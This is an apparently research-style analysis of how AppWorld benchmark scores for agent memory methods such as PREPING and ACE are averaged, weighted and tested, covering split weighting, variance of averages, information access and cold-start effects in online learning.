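| Scenario still incomplete | +0.15 points | +0.06 points |
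| Scenario now complete | +0.60 points | +0.24 points |

Averaging TGC and SGC gives a scenario one sixth of a point for one solved task, one third for two, and a full point for all three. The task that completes a scenario therefore adds four times as much as either of the other two. This is a defensible way to reward reliability, but few readers will realise that the average works this way.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) reports that memory raised a GPT-4.1 agent's TGC on Test-Normal from 69.6 to 73.2 and its SGC from 50.0 to 64.3. The agent solved six more tasks and completed eight more scenarios. Solved tasks in incomplete scenarios fell from 33 to 15, so most of the SGC gain came from how the solved tasks were grouped into scenarios. The mean of TGC and SGC rose by 8.9 points, although the share of tasks solved rose by only 3.6 percentage points.

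### Equal splits or equal tasks

The obvious alternative is to count every task equally. For TGC, that means

task-weighted TGC = (168 × Normal TGC + 417 × Challenge TGC) / 585

so Test-Normal gets 29 percent of the weight and Test-Challenge 71 percent. The table compares three averages for five of the methods that Choi and colleagues tested.

| Method | Published average | Mean of the two TGCs | TGC over all 585 tasks |
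|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.1 | 63.2 | 60.4 |
| Guided Exploration | 55.6 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| PREPING | 70.2 | 78.0 | 75.5 |
| ACE-Offline | 67.8 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| ACE-Online | 71.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

The "AppWorld average" for the same PREPING runs can therefore be 70.2, 75.5 or 78.0. The 91.1 percent that Cheng and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 is a share of all 585 tasks, so it should be compared with PREPING's 75.5.

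Counting every task equally gives the share of this benchmark's tasks that the agent solves. Counting the two sets equally estimates how the agent would do if half its work resembled Test-Normal and half resembled Test-Challenge. Neither mix describes any particular user, since the benchmark's designers chose how many tasks to put in each set. Precision gives little reason to prefer one average over the other. For Base, the standard error from a single run, treating tasks as independent, is about 2.2 points when the sets count equally and 2.0 when the tasks do.

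A reader who knows the likely mix can use it directly. If a share w of the work resembles Test-Normal, the expected TGC is

w × Normal TGC + (1 − w) × Challenge TGC

A method that leads on both sets also leads on their weighted average for every value of w. PREPING leads ACE-Offline by 1.0 TGC points on Normal and 3.2 on Challenge, so no weighting can reverse their order, although variation between runs could. If each method leads on one set, the winner depends on w.

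Wang and colleagues publish results in which the choice of average changes which model ranks higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without special training, had a TGC of 57.1 on Normal and 49.2 on Challenge. Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model, reached 69.2 and 40.7 after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on AppWorld's training tasks. The trained Qwen model is 3.1 points ahead on the four-number average, but Claude is 2.6 points ahead on task-weighted TGC. Wang and colleagues report the two sets separately and give no overall average, so readers can see that Qwen did better on Normal and Claude did better on Challenge. Princeton University also has separate leaderboards for *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge*.

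### Two reversals behind close averages

In the PREPING table, ACE-Online's average is 1.1 points higher than PREPING's, which looks like a near tie. The four columns show something else.

| PREPING minus ACE-Online | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| TGC | +3.3 | −6.1 |
| SGC | +4.7 | −6.2 |

When every task counts equally, PREPING trails by 3.4 TGC points (75.5 against 78.9), three times the gap between the published averages. By the formula above, PREPING has the higher expected TGC only if at least 65 percent of the work resembles Test-Normal.

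The runs support a real advantage for ACE-Online on the Challenge tasks but do not settle which method is better on the Normal tasks. On Challenge TGC, the Welch test used earlier gives t = 4.9 and a p-value of about 0.008, which remains below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the four columns. On Normal TGC, it gives t = 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.2, because ACE-Online's scores varied a lot there. The same test on the published averages gave a p-value of 0.59, so a reader who looked only at that result would miss the clearest difference between the two methods, which is on Challenge TGC.

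These p-values account only for noise between runs. If we generalize to other tasks like those in Test-Challenge, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for single runs, or 2.5 to 3.2 once we account for tasks being grouped into scenarios. The 6.1-point gap is then about two standard errors, which is only suggestive.

In the ACE paper, Zhang and colleagues report an even closer tie between the offline and online variants, both run with DeepSeek-V3.1, an earlier version of the model in the PREPING study. The online variant in this comparison started with a playbook from offline learning.

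| ACE variant | Normal TGC | Normal SGC | Challenge TGC | Challenge SGC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 76.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| Online | 69.6 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 48.9 | 59.5 |

The offline and online variants' averages differ by 0.1 points, but the offline variant's solve rate was 6.6 points higher on Normal tasks, and the online variant's was 8.7 points higher on Challenge tasks. When every task counts equally, the online variant leads by 4.3 points (67.0 against 62.7).

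The paper gives no standard deviations, so we cannot test these gaps as we did for PREPING. But the same pattern appears in the PREPING study, where ACE-Offline beat ACE-Online by 2.3 TGC points on Normal and lost by 9.3 on Challenge. Two teams, using different versions of the model, found that learning during the test helps more on Challenge and learning from the training tasks helps more on Normal.

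Zhang and colleagues also compare ACE with CUGA, an IBM agent that topped AppWorld's public leaderboard in September 2025 with an average of 60.3. They describe ACE as matching CUGA on average and surpassing it on Challenge, where ACE's online variant led by 8.4 TGC points and 0.7 SGC points. If the leaderboard's average is also the mean of the four scores, CUGA must have led by about 6 points on Normal, averaged over TGC and SGC. The paper's summary mentions the Challenge result but not the Normal one.

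An average can also hide that a gain comes from only one split. The small average gains of Direct Memory, Random Exploration and Guided Exploration over Base come entirely from Test-Normal. On Challenge, their TGC scores are 56.0, 55.9 and 56.6, slightly below the 56.7 of Base, which has no memory.

### The standard deviation of an average

The ± figures of the separate columns are not enough to calculate the ± next to their average. Suppose an agent's three runs score 80, 82 and 84 on Normal, and its Challenge scores are 56, 58 and 60. Each column has a standard deviation of 2.

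| Challenge scores, in run order | Averages of the three runs | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 56, 58, 60 | 68, 70, 72 | 2 |
| 60, 58, 56 | 70, 70, 70 | 0 |

A table would print 82 ± 2 and 58 ± 2 in both cases. Readers need to know whether the runs that scored well on one set also scored well on the other, and they can't tell from these figures.

The general formula uses covariances. The covariance of two columns is positive if they tend to rise and fall together from run to run, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. It equals r × s₁ × s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the columns and r is their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. For the mean of four columns,

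variance of the average = (sum of the 4 variances + 2 × sum of the 6 covariances) / 16

If every correlation is 1, the expression in brackets becomes the square of s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, and the standard deviation of the average is the mean of the four standard deviations. This is the highest possible value, since no correlation can exceed 1. If the columns are independent, the covariances are zero and the standard deviation of the average is √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)/4. Negative correlations can make it even lower.

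The four printed deviations for Direct Memory are 3.3, 7.7, 4.9 and 5.6. They sum to 21.5, so the upper bound is 5.4. Their squares sum to 125.55, so the figure would be 2.8 under independence. The table repeats the calculation for every method.

| Method | Upper bound (mean of the four) | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Direct Memory | 5.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
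| Random Exploration | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Guided Exploration | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| PREPING | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| ACE-Offline | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| ACE-Online | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Neither shortcut works, because Direct Memory's reported figure is close to the upper bound and ACE-Offline's is half of what independence would give. The reported figures are all possible, and they vary in a way that neither shortcut would produce, so Choi and colleagues very probably used the correct procedure, which is to average the four scores within each run and then take the standard deviation of those averages.

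The typical correlation between the columns, inferred from the reported figures, is about 0.9 for Direct Memory, 0.8 for PREPING and 0.4 for Base. Some positive correlation is inevitable because TGC and SGC on the same set come from the same attempts. Using one memory for both test sets raises it further, since a bad playbook lowers all four scores. PREPING uses one playbook for all 585 tasks, so its high correlation makes sense.

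For ACE-Offline, the typical correlation is about −0.3. TGC and SGC on the same set are unlikely to have moved far in opposite directions, so the runs that scored better on Normal probably scored worse on Challenge. Luck is enough to explain this, because three runs give almost no information about a correlation. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation over three runs still falls beyond 0.9 or −0.9 in 29 percent of cases. The pattern is therefore little evidence that some playbooks specialise in the training apps at the expense of the new ones.

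Because the covariances are missing, readers cannot test an average that the authors did not calculate. For example, the 3.4-point gap in task-weighted TGC between ACE-Online and PREPING has a p-value of about 0.03 if each method's two TGC columns are independent, and about 0.08 if they are perfectly correlated. Readers could quickly calculate the correct p-value from the three pairs of run scores for each method.

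Averaging within runs only makes sense if the paired scores belong together. For a method that builds a memory beforehand, the Normal score and the Challenge score of a run should come from the same memory. If a team built separate memories for the two sets, or an online method started each set with an empty playbook, then pairing the first Normal run with the first Challenge run is arbitrary. The team should then treat the sets as independent and calculate

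standard deviation of the average = √(s_N² + s_C²)/2

where s_N is the standard deviation of the per-run mean of TGC and SGC on Normal, and s_C is the same for Challenge.

### Which methods had met the Challenge apps

Whether Test-Challenge measures how well an agent copes with the unfamiliar, as readers often assume, depends on the method. Amazon and Gmail, the two apps that set Test-Challenge apart, do not appear in the training tasks or, as Wang and colleagues note, in the development and Test-Normal tasks. But both apps are installed in the simulated world, with documentation that any agent can look up, so a method that practises without the training tasks can use them freely.

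| Method | Contact with Amazon and Gmail before the test | TGC gain over Base, Normal | TGC gain over Base, Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Memory | Documentation only | +3.2 | −0.7 |
| Random Exploration | Free to use them | +4.0 | −0.8 |
| Guided Exploration | Free to use them, with a nudge towards unused APIs | +5.0 | −0.1 |
| PREPING | Practised with both | +14.1 | +15.5 |
| ACE-Offline | None | +13.1 | +12.3 |
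| ACE-Online | None, but meets them during the test | +10.8 | +21.6 |
| ACE-Online starting from PREPING's memory | Practised with both, and meets them again during the test | +16.5 | +23.4 |

In Choi and colleagues' published practice record, Amazon is the most-used app and Gmail the least-used. The practice tasks the agent solved included counting unread threads in an inbox and creating a draft email. The Challenge tasks are therefore new to PREPING but involve apps it has already used, while for ACE-Offline both the tasks and the apps are new.

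Part of PREPING's lead over ACE-Offline on Challenge may therefore come from its contact with the two apps. The lead is 3.2 points on Challenge and 1.0 on Normal, where neither method has this advantage. We would expect a larger lead on Challenge if practice with the apps helped, but the 2.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 from run noise alone, so it could easily be chance. Access to the apps clearly wasn't enough by itself, because the two exploration methods could also try Amazon and Gmail freely, and their memories did not improve the Challenge score.

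ACE-Online begins Test-Challenge without any knowledge of Amazon or Gmail, but every task involves at least one of them, so after a few dozen tasks they are no longer new. Its Challenge score therefore averages over an early period with unfamiliar apps and a much longer period with familiar ones.

The length of the test set also affects an online method's score. Choi and colleagues measured the start-up period on Test-Normal, using 18 shuffled sequences of 30 tasks. ACE-Online solved 74.4 percent of the first ten tasks, compared with 80.4 percent over the whole set. Test-Challenge is two and a half times as long as Test-Normal, so the slow start makes up a smaller share of the score, and the agent has more tasks to learn from. This could explain some of ACE-Online's advantage on Challenge. An online method's scores on the two sets are therefore not strictly comparable. A team could check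 the effect by scoring the method on random Challenge sequences of 168 tasks, the length of Test-Normal.

The last row of the table suggests that PREPING learns something from real tasks that it did not learn from practising with both apps. Updating its memory during the test adds 2.4 TGC points on Normal and 7.9 on Challenge. This may be because Challenge tasks are much longer than PREPING's practice tasks, or because PREPING had used Gmail so little. ACE-Online averaged 24.3 steps on Challenge tasks, while PREPING's practice tasks took 9.5. The paper reports no standard deviations for the combined method, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain.

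### Difficulty and unfamiliar apps

A drop from Normal to Challenge therefore has at least two possible causes, since the tasks are harder and the apps may be new. Papers tend to mention whichever cause is relevant to their own topic. *ExpHarness* (2026) calls Test-Challenge a "compositional" split that requires long sequences across several apps, while Gupta and colleagues describe its tasks as both more complex and involving unseen apps. Step counts suggest that task difficulty contributes, since ACE-Online averaged 19.1 steps on Normal tasks, five fewer than on Challenge tasks. But step counts can't separate the two causes, because an agent also uses steps to look up an app it doesn't know.

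AppWorld labels each scenario as easy, medium or hard, so results can be roughly separated by difficulty. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) report scores for each level in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*. They don't list the number of scenarios per level, but it can be inferred from the percentages. On Normal, for example, SGC scores of 84.2, 62.5 and 47.6 match 16 of 19, 10 of 16 and 10 of 21 scenarios. These counts add up to the correct total of 56 scenarios and reproduce the overall SGC of 64.3.

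| Level | Scenarios in Normal | Scenarios in Challenge | TGC of DeepSeek-V3.2 on Normal, no memory | The same with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 | 24 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| Medium | 16 | 50 | 81.2 | 97.9 |
| Hard | 21 | 65 | 66.7 | 77.8 |

The Normal and Challenge sets differ less in difficulty than their names suggest. More than a third of the Normal scenarios are hard, and about a sixth of the Challenge scenarios are easy.

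Without memory, this agent scored 79.8 on Normal and 60.4 on Challenge, a drop of 19.4 points. To see how much of the drop the mix of levels explains, we can give the agent's Normal scores the weights of the Challenge set:

(24 × 93.0 + 50 × 81.2 + 65 × 66.7) / 139 = 76.5

If the agent had done as well on each level of Challenge as on the same level of Normal, it would have scored 76.5 on Challenge. The mix of levels therefore explains 3.3 points of the drop and leaves 16 unexplained. With memory, the agent scored 89.3 on Normal and 72.9 on Challenge. The same calculation gives an expected Challenge score of 88.0, so the mix explains 1.3 points and leaves 15 unexplained.

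The remaining 15 or 16 points cannot be attributed to unfamiliar apps alone, because the three difficulty levels are coarse and a hard Challenge task may be harder than a hard Normal task for other reasons. The official difficulty level also did not predict Claude Opus 4.6's failures on Challenge. Without memory, it solved 73.6 percent of the easy tasks, 72.0 percent of the medium ones and 73.3 percent of the hard ones.

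With memory, Opus then solved 16 more of the 72 easy tasks, raising its score on them to 95.8. All the advice in memory came from training and development tasks, none of which use Amazon or Gmail. This was a single run on 24 scenarios, but it suggests that many failures in unfamiliar apps come from general mistakes, such as reading only the first page of a list.

Other results show that experience from the training apps can carry over to new ones. Jayaram and colleagues found that memory raised DeepSeek-V3.2's TGC by 9.5 points on Normal and 12.5 on Challenge. In the ACE paper, offline learning raised TGC by 12.5 points on Normal and 15.8 on Challenge. Gupta and colleagues found much less transfer with GPT-4o. Replacing a single fixed example in the prompt with well-chosen ones raised TGC by 15.2 points on Normal but only 5.1 on Challenge. General advice may transfer to new apps better than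 examples do, though the studies also differ in their models and baselines.

These results matter for any paper that tests only on Normal. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* reports that memory more than doubled SGC on hard Normal scenarios, from 19.1 to 47.6 percent (4 to 10 of 21 scenarios). This is evidence about difficult tasks in familiar apps, so it can't show whether the same memory would help in new apps.

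The existing scores can't fully separate the two causes, because every Challenge task needs an app from outside the training set and no Normal task does. A team could separate them much better by running PREPING twice with the same number of practice tasks, once as usual and once with Amazon and Gmail removed from both the documentation and the practice environment. The difference between the two Challenge scores would measure how much it helps the agent to have seen the apps beforehand. The Test-Normal score would serve as a check, although it might rise slightly in the second run because the agent would spend more of its practice on the apps that Normal uses.

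### Reporting the drop

Since the two sets contain different tasks, an author who reports a drop should give both scores, the difference between them and the uncertainty of that difference. For run noise, the formula is

variance of the drop = Normal variance + Challenge variance − 2 × covariance

The covariance has a minus sign in the variance of the drop. If a good memory raises both scores, the average varies more from run to run but the drop varies less. As with the average, the author should calculate the drop within each run and then take the standard deviation across runs.

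Readers who have only the printed deviations can assume that the two sets are independent. Base's TGC drops by 12.9 points from Normal to Challenge, with a standard error of 1.4 from run noise. PREPING's drops by 11.5, with a standard error of 0.9. The two drops differ by 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so these runs give no reason to believe that PREPING's memory makes the agent lose less on Challenge. ACE-Online drops by only 2.1 points, which is 10.8 less than Base. That difference is more than four standard errors, but the length of the test set may account for part of it.

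Task noise is larger, and pairing cannot reduce it for a single agent's drop because no task appears in both sets. For Base, the scenario-based standard errors for one run are 4.2 to 5.1 points on Normal and 2.8 to 3.6 on Challenge. The standard error of the drop is therefore 5 to 6 points, and a 95 percent interval around the 12.9-point drop extends at least 10 points in each direction. We can be confident that Base did worse on the 417 Challenge tasks than on the 168 Normal tasks, but how much harder Challenge-style tasks are in general remains very uncertain.

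Pairing can still help when comparing methods. The useful quantity is the gain on Challenge minus the gain on Normal, which for PREPING over Base is 15.5 − 14.1 = 1.4 points. Anyone with per-task results can calculate an interval for this difference with the clustered bootstrap described earlier, drawing 56 scenarios from Normal and 139 from Challenge separately and keeping each scenario's variants and both methods' results together. For memory methods, the interval covers only the memories the team built, so the author should also report the gain for each memory.

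The choice of scale can change which method seems to cope better with Challenge. From Normal to Challenge, PREPING loses slightly fewer points than Base and a smaller share of its Normal score (14 percent against 19). But its failure rate rises by 71 percent, from 16.3 to 27.8 percent, while Base's rises by 42 percent, from 30.4 to 43.3 percent. A strong agent has few failures on Normal, so the same number of additional failures is a larger proportional increase. An author who claims that a method is more robust on Challenge should state the scale and print both scores, so that readers can check the claim on other scales.

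## What pre-task and task-informed methods are allowed to know

Before the test, a method may have gained an advantage from contact with Amazon and Gmail, studying the documentation, practising freely, or seeing real tasks with their correct solutions. Choi and colleagues distinguish pre-task from task-informed methods, which separates PREPING from ACE, but methods within each group can still differ greatly in these advantages.

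For AppWorld, the table shows what each method could learn from. "Outcomes" are reference solutions or the checker's verdicts. The table includes Dynamic Cheatsheet because Zhang and colleagues compare online ACE with it. Dynamic Cheatsheet is an earlier method that keeps one sheet of notes and rewrites it after every task. Every agent, including Base, can also look up documentation while working on a test task.

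| Method | Documentation in advance | Free use of the apps | Training tasks | Test tasks in sequence | Repeated passes over test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (no memory) | no | no | no | no | no |
| Direct Memory | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Random and Guided Exploration | yes | yes | starting worlds only | no | no |
| PREPING | yes | yes, on invented tasks | no | no | no |
| ACE-Offline | no | no | with outcomes | no | no |
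| ACE-Online in the PREPING study | no | no | no | without outcomes | similar variants only |
| ACE-Online, main result of the ACE paper | no | no | yes, as a warm-up | without outcomes | similar variants only |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | no | no | no | without outcomes | similar variants only |

No method may attempt the test tasks twice, but online methods come close to doing so on AppWorld, where each scenario has three variants. When the tasks are in random order, the agent attempts the first variant with no notes from that scenario. By the time it reaches the other two, it has already attempted a nearly identical request and written notes on it. Two thirds of the test tasks are therefore near-repeats for an online method, while the other methods never practise on a variant of a test task. Authors could measure this advantage by separately scoring the variant the agent attempts first in each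 scenario.

The exploration methods also used some information from the training tasks. Choi and colleagues let the agent explore once in each of the 90 simulated worlds that belong to the training tasks, without showing it the instructions. A starting world can contain clues about its task, since a request about shared bills needs a world with bills in it. Any such help went to PREPING's rivals, so it doesn't weaken PREPING's lead over them. Choi and colleagues don't state which worlds PREPING itself practised in. Authors should report this, because practice in the test worlds would let the agent see the test users' contacts and files.

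Outcomes added little to the agent's average score on AppWorld in the ACE paper. The agent averaged 42.4 without a playbook. Learning from the training tasks without outcomes raised this by 14.8 points to 57.2, and adding outcomes raised it another 2.2 points to 59.4. AppWorld returns an error message when the agent's code fails, so the agent gets useful feedback even without outcomes.

FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, provides no such feedback. Offline ACE gained 7.6 points there when given the correct answers and 0.4 without them. Online ACE gained 6.0 points with them and lost 3.4 without them. A table that lists a method only as "online" therefore omits whether it was given the correct answers, which can decide whether the method helps at all.

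### How ACE builds its playbook

ACE divides the work among three roles, all played by the same language model. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' prompts, a user asks how much money went to roommates. The agent answers 79, but the correct total is 1,068.

1. The Generator attempts the task with the current playbook in its prompt. In the example, it guessed who the roommates were from words such as "rent" in the descriptions of Venmo payments.
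2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what went wrong and why. If the set-up allows outcomes, it also sees the reference code and the test report. Here it concluded that the agent should have searched the phone's contacts for roommates. It can revise its analysis in up to five rounds, and it marks existing playbook items as helpful, harmful or neutral.
3. The Curator compares the lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing. In this case it added a rule to take relationships from the phone app and never to guess them from payment descriptions.
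4. Ordinary program code, with no language model involved, gives the new item an identifier and adds it to the playbook. It also merges items that say nearly the same thing.

Offline, ACE may go through the training tasks up to five times. Online, it goes through the test tasks only once.

The Curator adds items instead of rewriting the playbook because rewriting can erase most of its contents. When Zhang and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, its accuracy was 66.7 percent with 18,282 tokens of notes. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent of an agent with no notes. Offline ACE scored 76.2 on Test-Normal TGC with incremental updates and 67.3 without them.

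Choi and colleagues use the same Reflector and Curator for every memory method in their table. This is a strength of the study, because differences between the methods come from the experience collected and not from how it was written up. Only the outcome slot changes. It holds the benchmark's correct result for ACE-Offline, the Validator's judgment for PREPING, and nothing for ACE-Online.

### Exploration without goals

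Direct Memory samples parts of the documentation, formats them to look like a record of calls and results, and passes them to the Reflector. The prompt for Random Exploration tells the agent to try different apps, vary the parameters, test unexpected combinations and stop when it has explored enough. Guided Exploration adds the list of APIs already visited.

On AppWorld, neither kind of exploration gained more than 2.5 points over Base on average. Both gained much more on BFCL v3, where Base averaged 33.8, Guided Exploration 43.9 and Random Exploration 46.1, so exploration without goals can produce useful memory. BFCL tasks take about half as many steps as AppWorld tasks, so knowing how single functions behave may help more there, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

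The quality of the explorer also matters. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi et al., 2026) studies an approach called Explore-then-Act in three text-based environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agent first spends a fixed number of steps in the environment without a task. It then summarises what it found, such as the layout, what the objects do and which actions failed. Only then does it receive the task, with the summary in its prompt.

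As described, Explore-then-Act has the agent explore the same environment in which it will then work, so its notes can record where things are. The AppWorld explorers explored the training worlds instead, so they could learn only general lessons. An information table therefore needs a separate column for Explore-then-Act, showing access to the test task's starting world without the task's instruction.

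To isolate the value of exploration, Ye and colleagues had different models explore but used one small model, Qwen3-4B, to carry out all the tasks. They prepared a list of places, objects and possible actions, and scored each explorer by the percentage it discovered.

| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
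| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Agents did worse with poor notes than with no notes. An exploration baseline therefore tests a particular explorer as well as the general idea of exploration. In Choi and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 learned little of use on AppWorld with these two prompts, but a stronger explorer might learn more.

Ye and colleagues also trained models to explore, alternating between rewards for discoveries and rewards for completed tasks. An exploration phase raised the average success rate of one of these models from 70.9 to 73.1 percent, but lowered that of a model trained only on tasks by about one percentage point. The training tasks came from the same three kinds of environment, so the trained explorer is task-informed through its weights, even if its notes contain no tasks.

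Researchers sometimes judge exploration by how much of an environment the agent covers. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, trained an agent to trigger program code it had not triggered before. On ten unfamiliar web apps, it did so in an average of 20.7 of 50 steps, compared with 8.4 for the better of two other small agents. They did not test whether exploring this way helps an agent complete tasks.

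Choi and colleagues' tests of reduced versions of PREPING suggest that API coverage alone is a poor guide to performance. Filtering out impossible tasks mattered far more than doubling the number of APIs used in practice. The unfiltered version used about 66 different APIs and scored 47.8 on Test-Normal TGC. A filtered version without the practice history used 42 and scored 80.3. Another filtered version, which had the history but no notes about the environment, used 82 and scored 81.5.

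### The argument from matching a better-informed rival

Choi and colleagues call PREPING competitive with task-informed methods even though it used no real tasks. A reader might go further and argue that a method that matches rivals who knew more must be the better method. Applied to ACE-Offline, the argument has four premises:

1. PREPING scores at least as high as ACE-Offline.
2. ACE-Offline had all the information PREPING had, and more.
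3. A good method does at least as well when it has more information.
4. The two methods were otherwise on equal terms, with the same model and comparable resources.

The first premise is uncertain, because the three runs cannot rule out a small deficit, as the earlier test showed.

The second premise is false because ACE-Offline and PREPING each had information the other lacked. ACE-Offline had 90 human-written tasks with correct outcomes, but none involved Amazon or Gmail. PREPING had no such tasks but practised with both apps. The same is true of ACE-Online and PREPING, since ACE-Online learned from the test tasks but started them without any practice.

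One could defend the premise as a claim about what a method may use, rather than what it does use. A team that has training tasks may also let its agent practise with Amazon, so the offline setting allows everything a pre-task method may do, even though ACE-Offline doesn't include such practice. A clear win for PREPING would then show that ACE-Offline leaves useful information unused, not that PREPING learns more from the same experience.

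The third premise also has exceptions. PREPING's unfiltered version had far more information than Base and scored 22 points lower. Dynamic Cheatsheet lost 3.7 points on the two financial benchmarks when it learned without correct answers. Extra information can also make no difference. On Test-Challenge, Base scored 56.7 and Direct Memory 56.0, which shows that Direct Memory's documentation notes didn't help, not that Base used its information especially well.

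The fourth premise concerns practice budgets and how carefully a team sets up its baselines, which need a comparison of their own.

Some comparisons in the paper do satisfy the second premise, because one method adds information to another and keeps the rest.

| Less information | More information | What is added | Test-Normal TGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | PREPING | documentation and practice | 69.6 → 83.7 |
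| PREPING | Task-Seeded PREPING | ten solved training tasks | 83.7 → 85.1 |
| PREPING | PREPING+ACE | test tasks in sequence | 83.7 → 86.1 |
| ACE-Online | PREPING+ACE | practice in advance | 80.4 → 86.1 |

Task-Seeded PREPING starts with the instructions of ten training tasks in its construction notes and lessons from their solutions in its solver memory. The paper reports no standard deviations for this version or for PREPING+ACE, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Still, these comparisons estimate what a given kind of information adds to a given method, whereas comparing PREPING with ACE-Offline changes both the method and the information.

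### Separate blocks, with the other block as a reference

Pre-task and task-informed methods have different kinds of access, which is a good reason to print them in separate blocks, as Choi and colleagues do. Someone connecting an agent to new software may have no tasks to learn from, and so can't use ACE-Offline however well it scores. The paper appropriately marks the best pre-task method in bold and leaves the task-informed methods unmarked.

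The pre-task rules allowed Direct Memory to run code, though it never did. Its low score is therefore a fair result for a method that relies on documentation alone, just as PREPING's high score is fair for a method that practises. The task-informed methods differ more in what they were allowed to know. ACE-Offline received outcomes before the test, while ACE-Online received tasks without outcomes during it, and neither could have used the other's information under its own rules. Ranking those two against each other raises the same problem as ranking either against PREPING.

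The second block is still a useful reference point because it shows roughly how much real tasks help in an environment, and so how much a pre-task method might be missing. One simple measure is PREPING's gain over Base divided by ACE-Online's gain over Base.

| Benchmark | PREPING's gain | ACE-Online's gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 17.1 | 18.2 | 94% |
| BFCL v3 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 108% |
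| MCP-Universe | 5.4 | 9.1 | 59% |

These shares are noisy, especially the last, where both gains are small. On AppWorld and BFCL v3, self-practice delivered about as much as learning from users' tasks, while on MCP-Universe it may have missed much of what those tasks could teach. This reading of the table doesn't rank the methods, and it assumes only that PREPING had no access to tasks, not the subset premise.

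### Testing a method that learns during the test

An online method changes as the test proceeds, so its score depends on details that don't affect a frozen playbook. Zhang and colleagues follow the essential rule, which is to predict first and update afterwards:

1. The agent attempts the next task with the memory it has.
2. The checker scores that attempt, and the score stands.
3. The agent updates its memory from the record of the attempt. It sees the outcome only if the set-up allows it.
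4. The agent moves on to the next task.

If the agent could update its memory from a task and then retry that task for credit, the score would partly measure how well the agent remembers the answer.

The team also has to fix and report the task order. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the test set and gave every online method the same shuffled order. That makes the comparison fair but covers only one order, and another might favour a different method. Grouping the variants of a scenario lets the agent apply a lesson immediately, while spreading them out tests whether the agent retains the lesson through many updates. Running several tasks at once also changes the test, because each task starts with fewer lessons from earlier ones.

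Several orders are therefore better than one. Results within an order depend on each other, since an early mistake can enter the memory and affect every later task. The collapse of Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes is an extreme case, in which one bad rewrite put all the following tasks at a disadvantage. Grouping tasks by scenario, as in the clustered standard errors described earlier, does not capture this. The simplest remedy is to treat each complete pass as one observation. If two methods go through the same O orders, the team takes the difference between their scores in each order and calculates

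standard error = (standard deviation of the O differences) / √O

With three orders, the 95 percent interval again extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean. Choi and colleagues do not say whether their three ACE-Online runs used different orders. If all three used the same order, the reported spread does not include variation due to order.

### The cold-start test

The slow start of an online method with an empty memory is called a cold start. Choi and colleagues measured it in the 18 shuffled streams of 30 Test-Normal tasks mentioned earlier. The first ten tasks of each stream give 180 attempts in total.

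| Method | First ten tasks | All of Test-Normal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Online | 74.4% (134 of 180) | 80.4% | −6.0 |
| PREPING | 79.4% (143 of 180) | 83.7% | −4.3 |
| PREPING+ACE | 82.2% (148 of 180) | 86.1% | −3.9 |

The paper describes ACE-Online's 74.4 percent as much closer to Base's 69.6 than to its own full score of 80.4, and takes this as a clear cold start, but the distances are 4.8 and 6.0 points. PREPING's scores, in the middle row, raise a bigger problem. PREPING's memory is frozen, so it has no cold start and should do equally well at any position. Yet it also scored 4.3 points lower on the first ten tasks than on the whole set. Either those tasks happened to be harder than average, which would have lowered ACE-Online's score too, or PREPING was unlucky.

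A fairer estimate of the cold-start effect compares PREPING's lead over ACE-Online on the first ten tasks with its lead on the whole of Test-Normal. The leads are 5.0 and 3.3 points, which puts the effect at only 1.7 points. The standard error of the 5.0-point lead alone is about 4.4 points if we treat the attempts as independent, so these streams are consistent with a sizeable cold-start effect or with none.

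*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design that would avoid the problem. It compares an agent that keeps its memory with a matched agent whose memory is reset, so the difference isolates the effect of accumulated experience. For the AppWorld streams, this would mean running the agent with an empty memory on the same tasks in the same positions. If the benefit of ACE-Online's memory grew from zero at the first task to about 10 points later in the stream, that would show a cold start regardless of how hard the first tasks were.

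A second measurement, tool coverage, supports the idea of a cold start more directly. ACE-Online needed 58 test tasks before its experience covered the tools as well as PREPING's practice had. On the basic category of BFCL v3, it had not caught up after all 200 tasks. But the reduced versions of PREPING showed that wide coverage and high scores don't always go together.

The short streams also leave out much of what an online method gains during a full test. A random stream of 30 tasks contains only about five pairs of variants from the same scenario, so the agent can rarely reuse a lesson on a nearly identical task.

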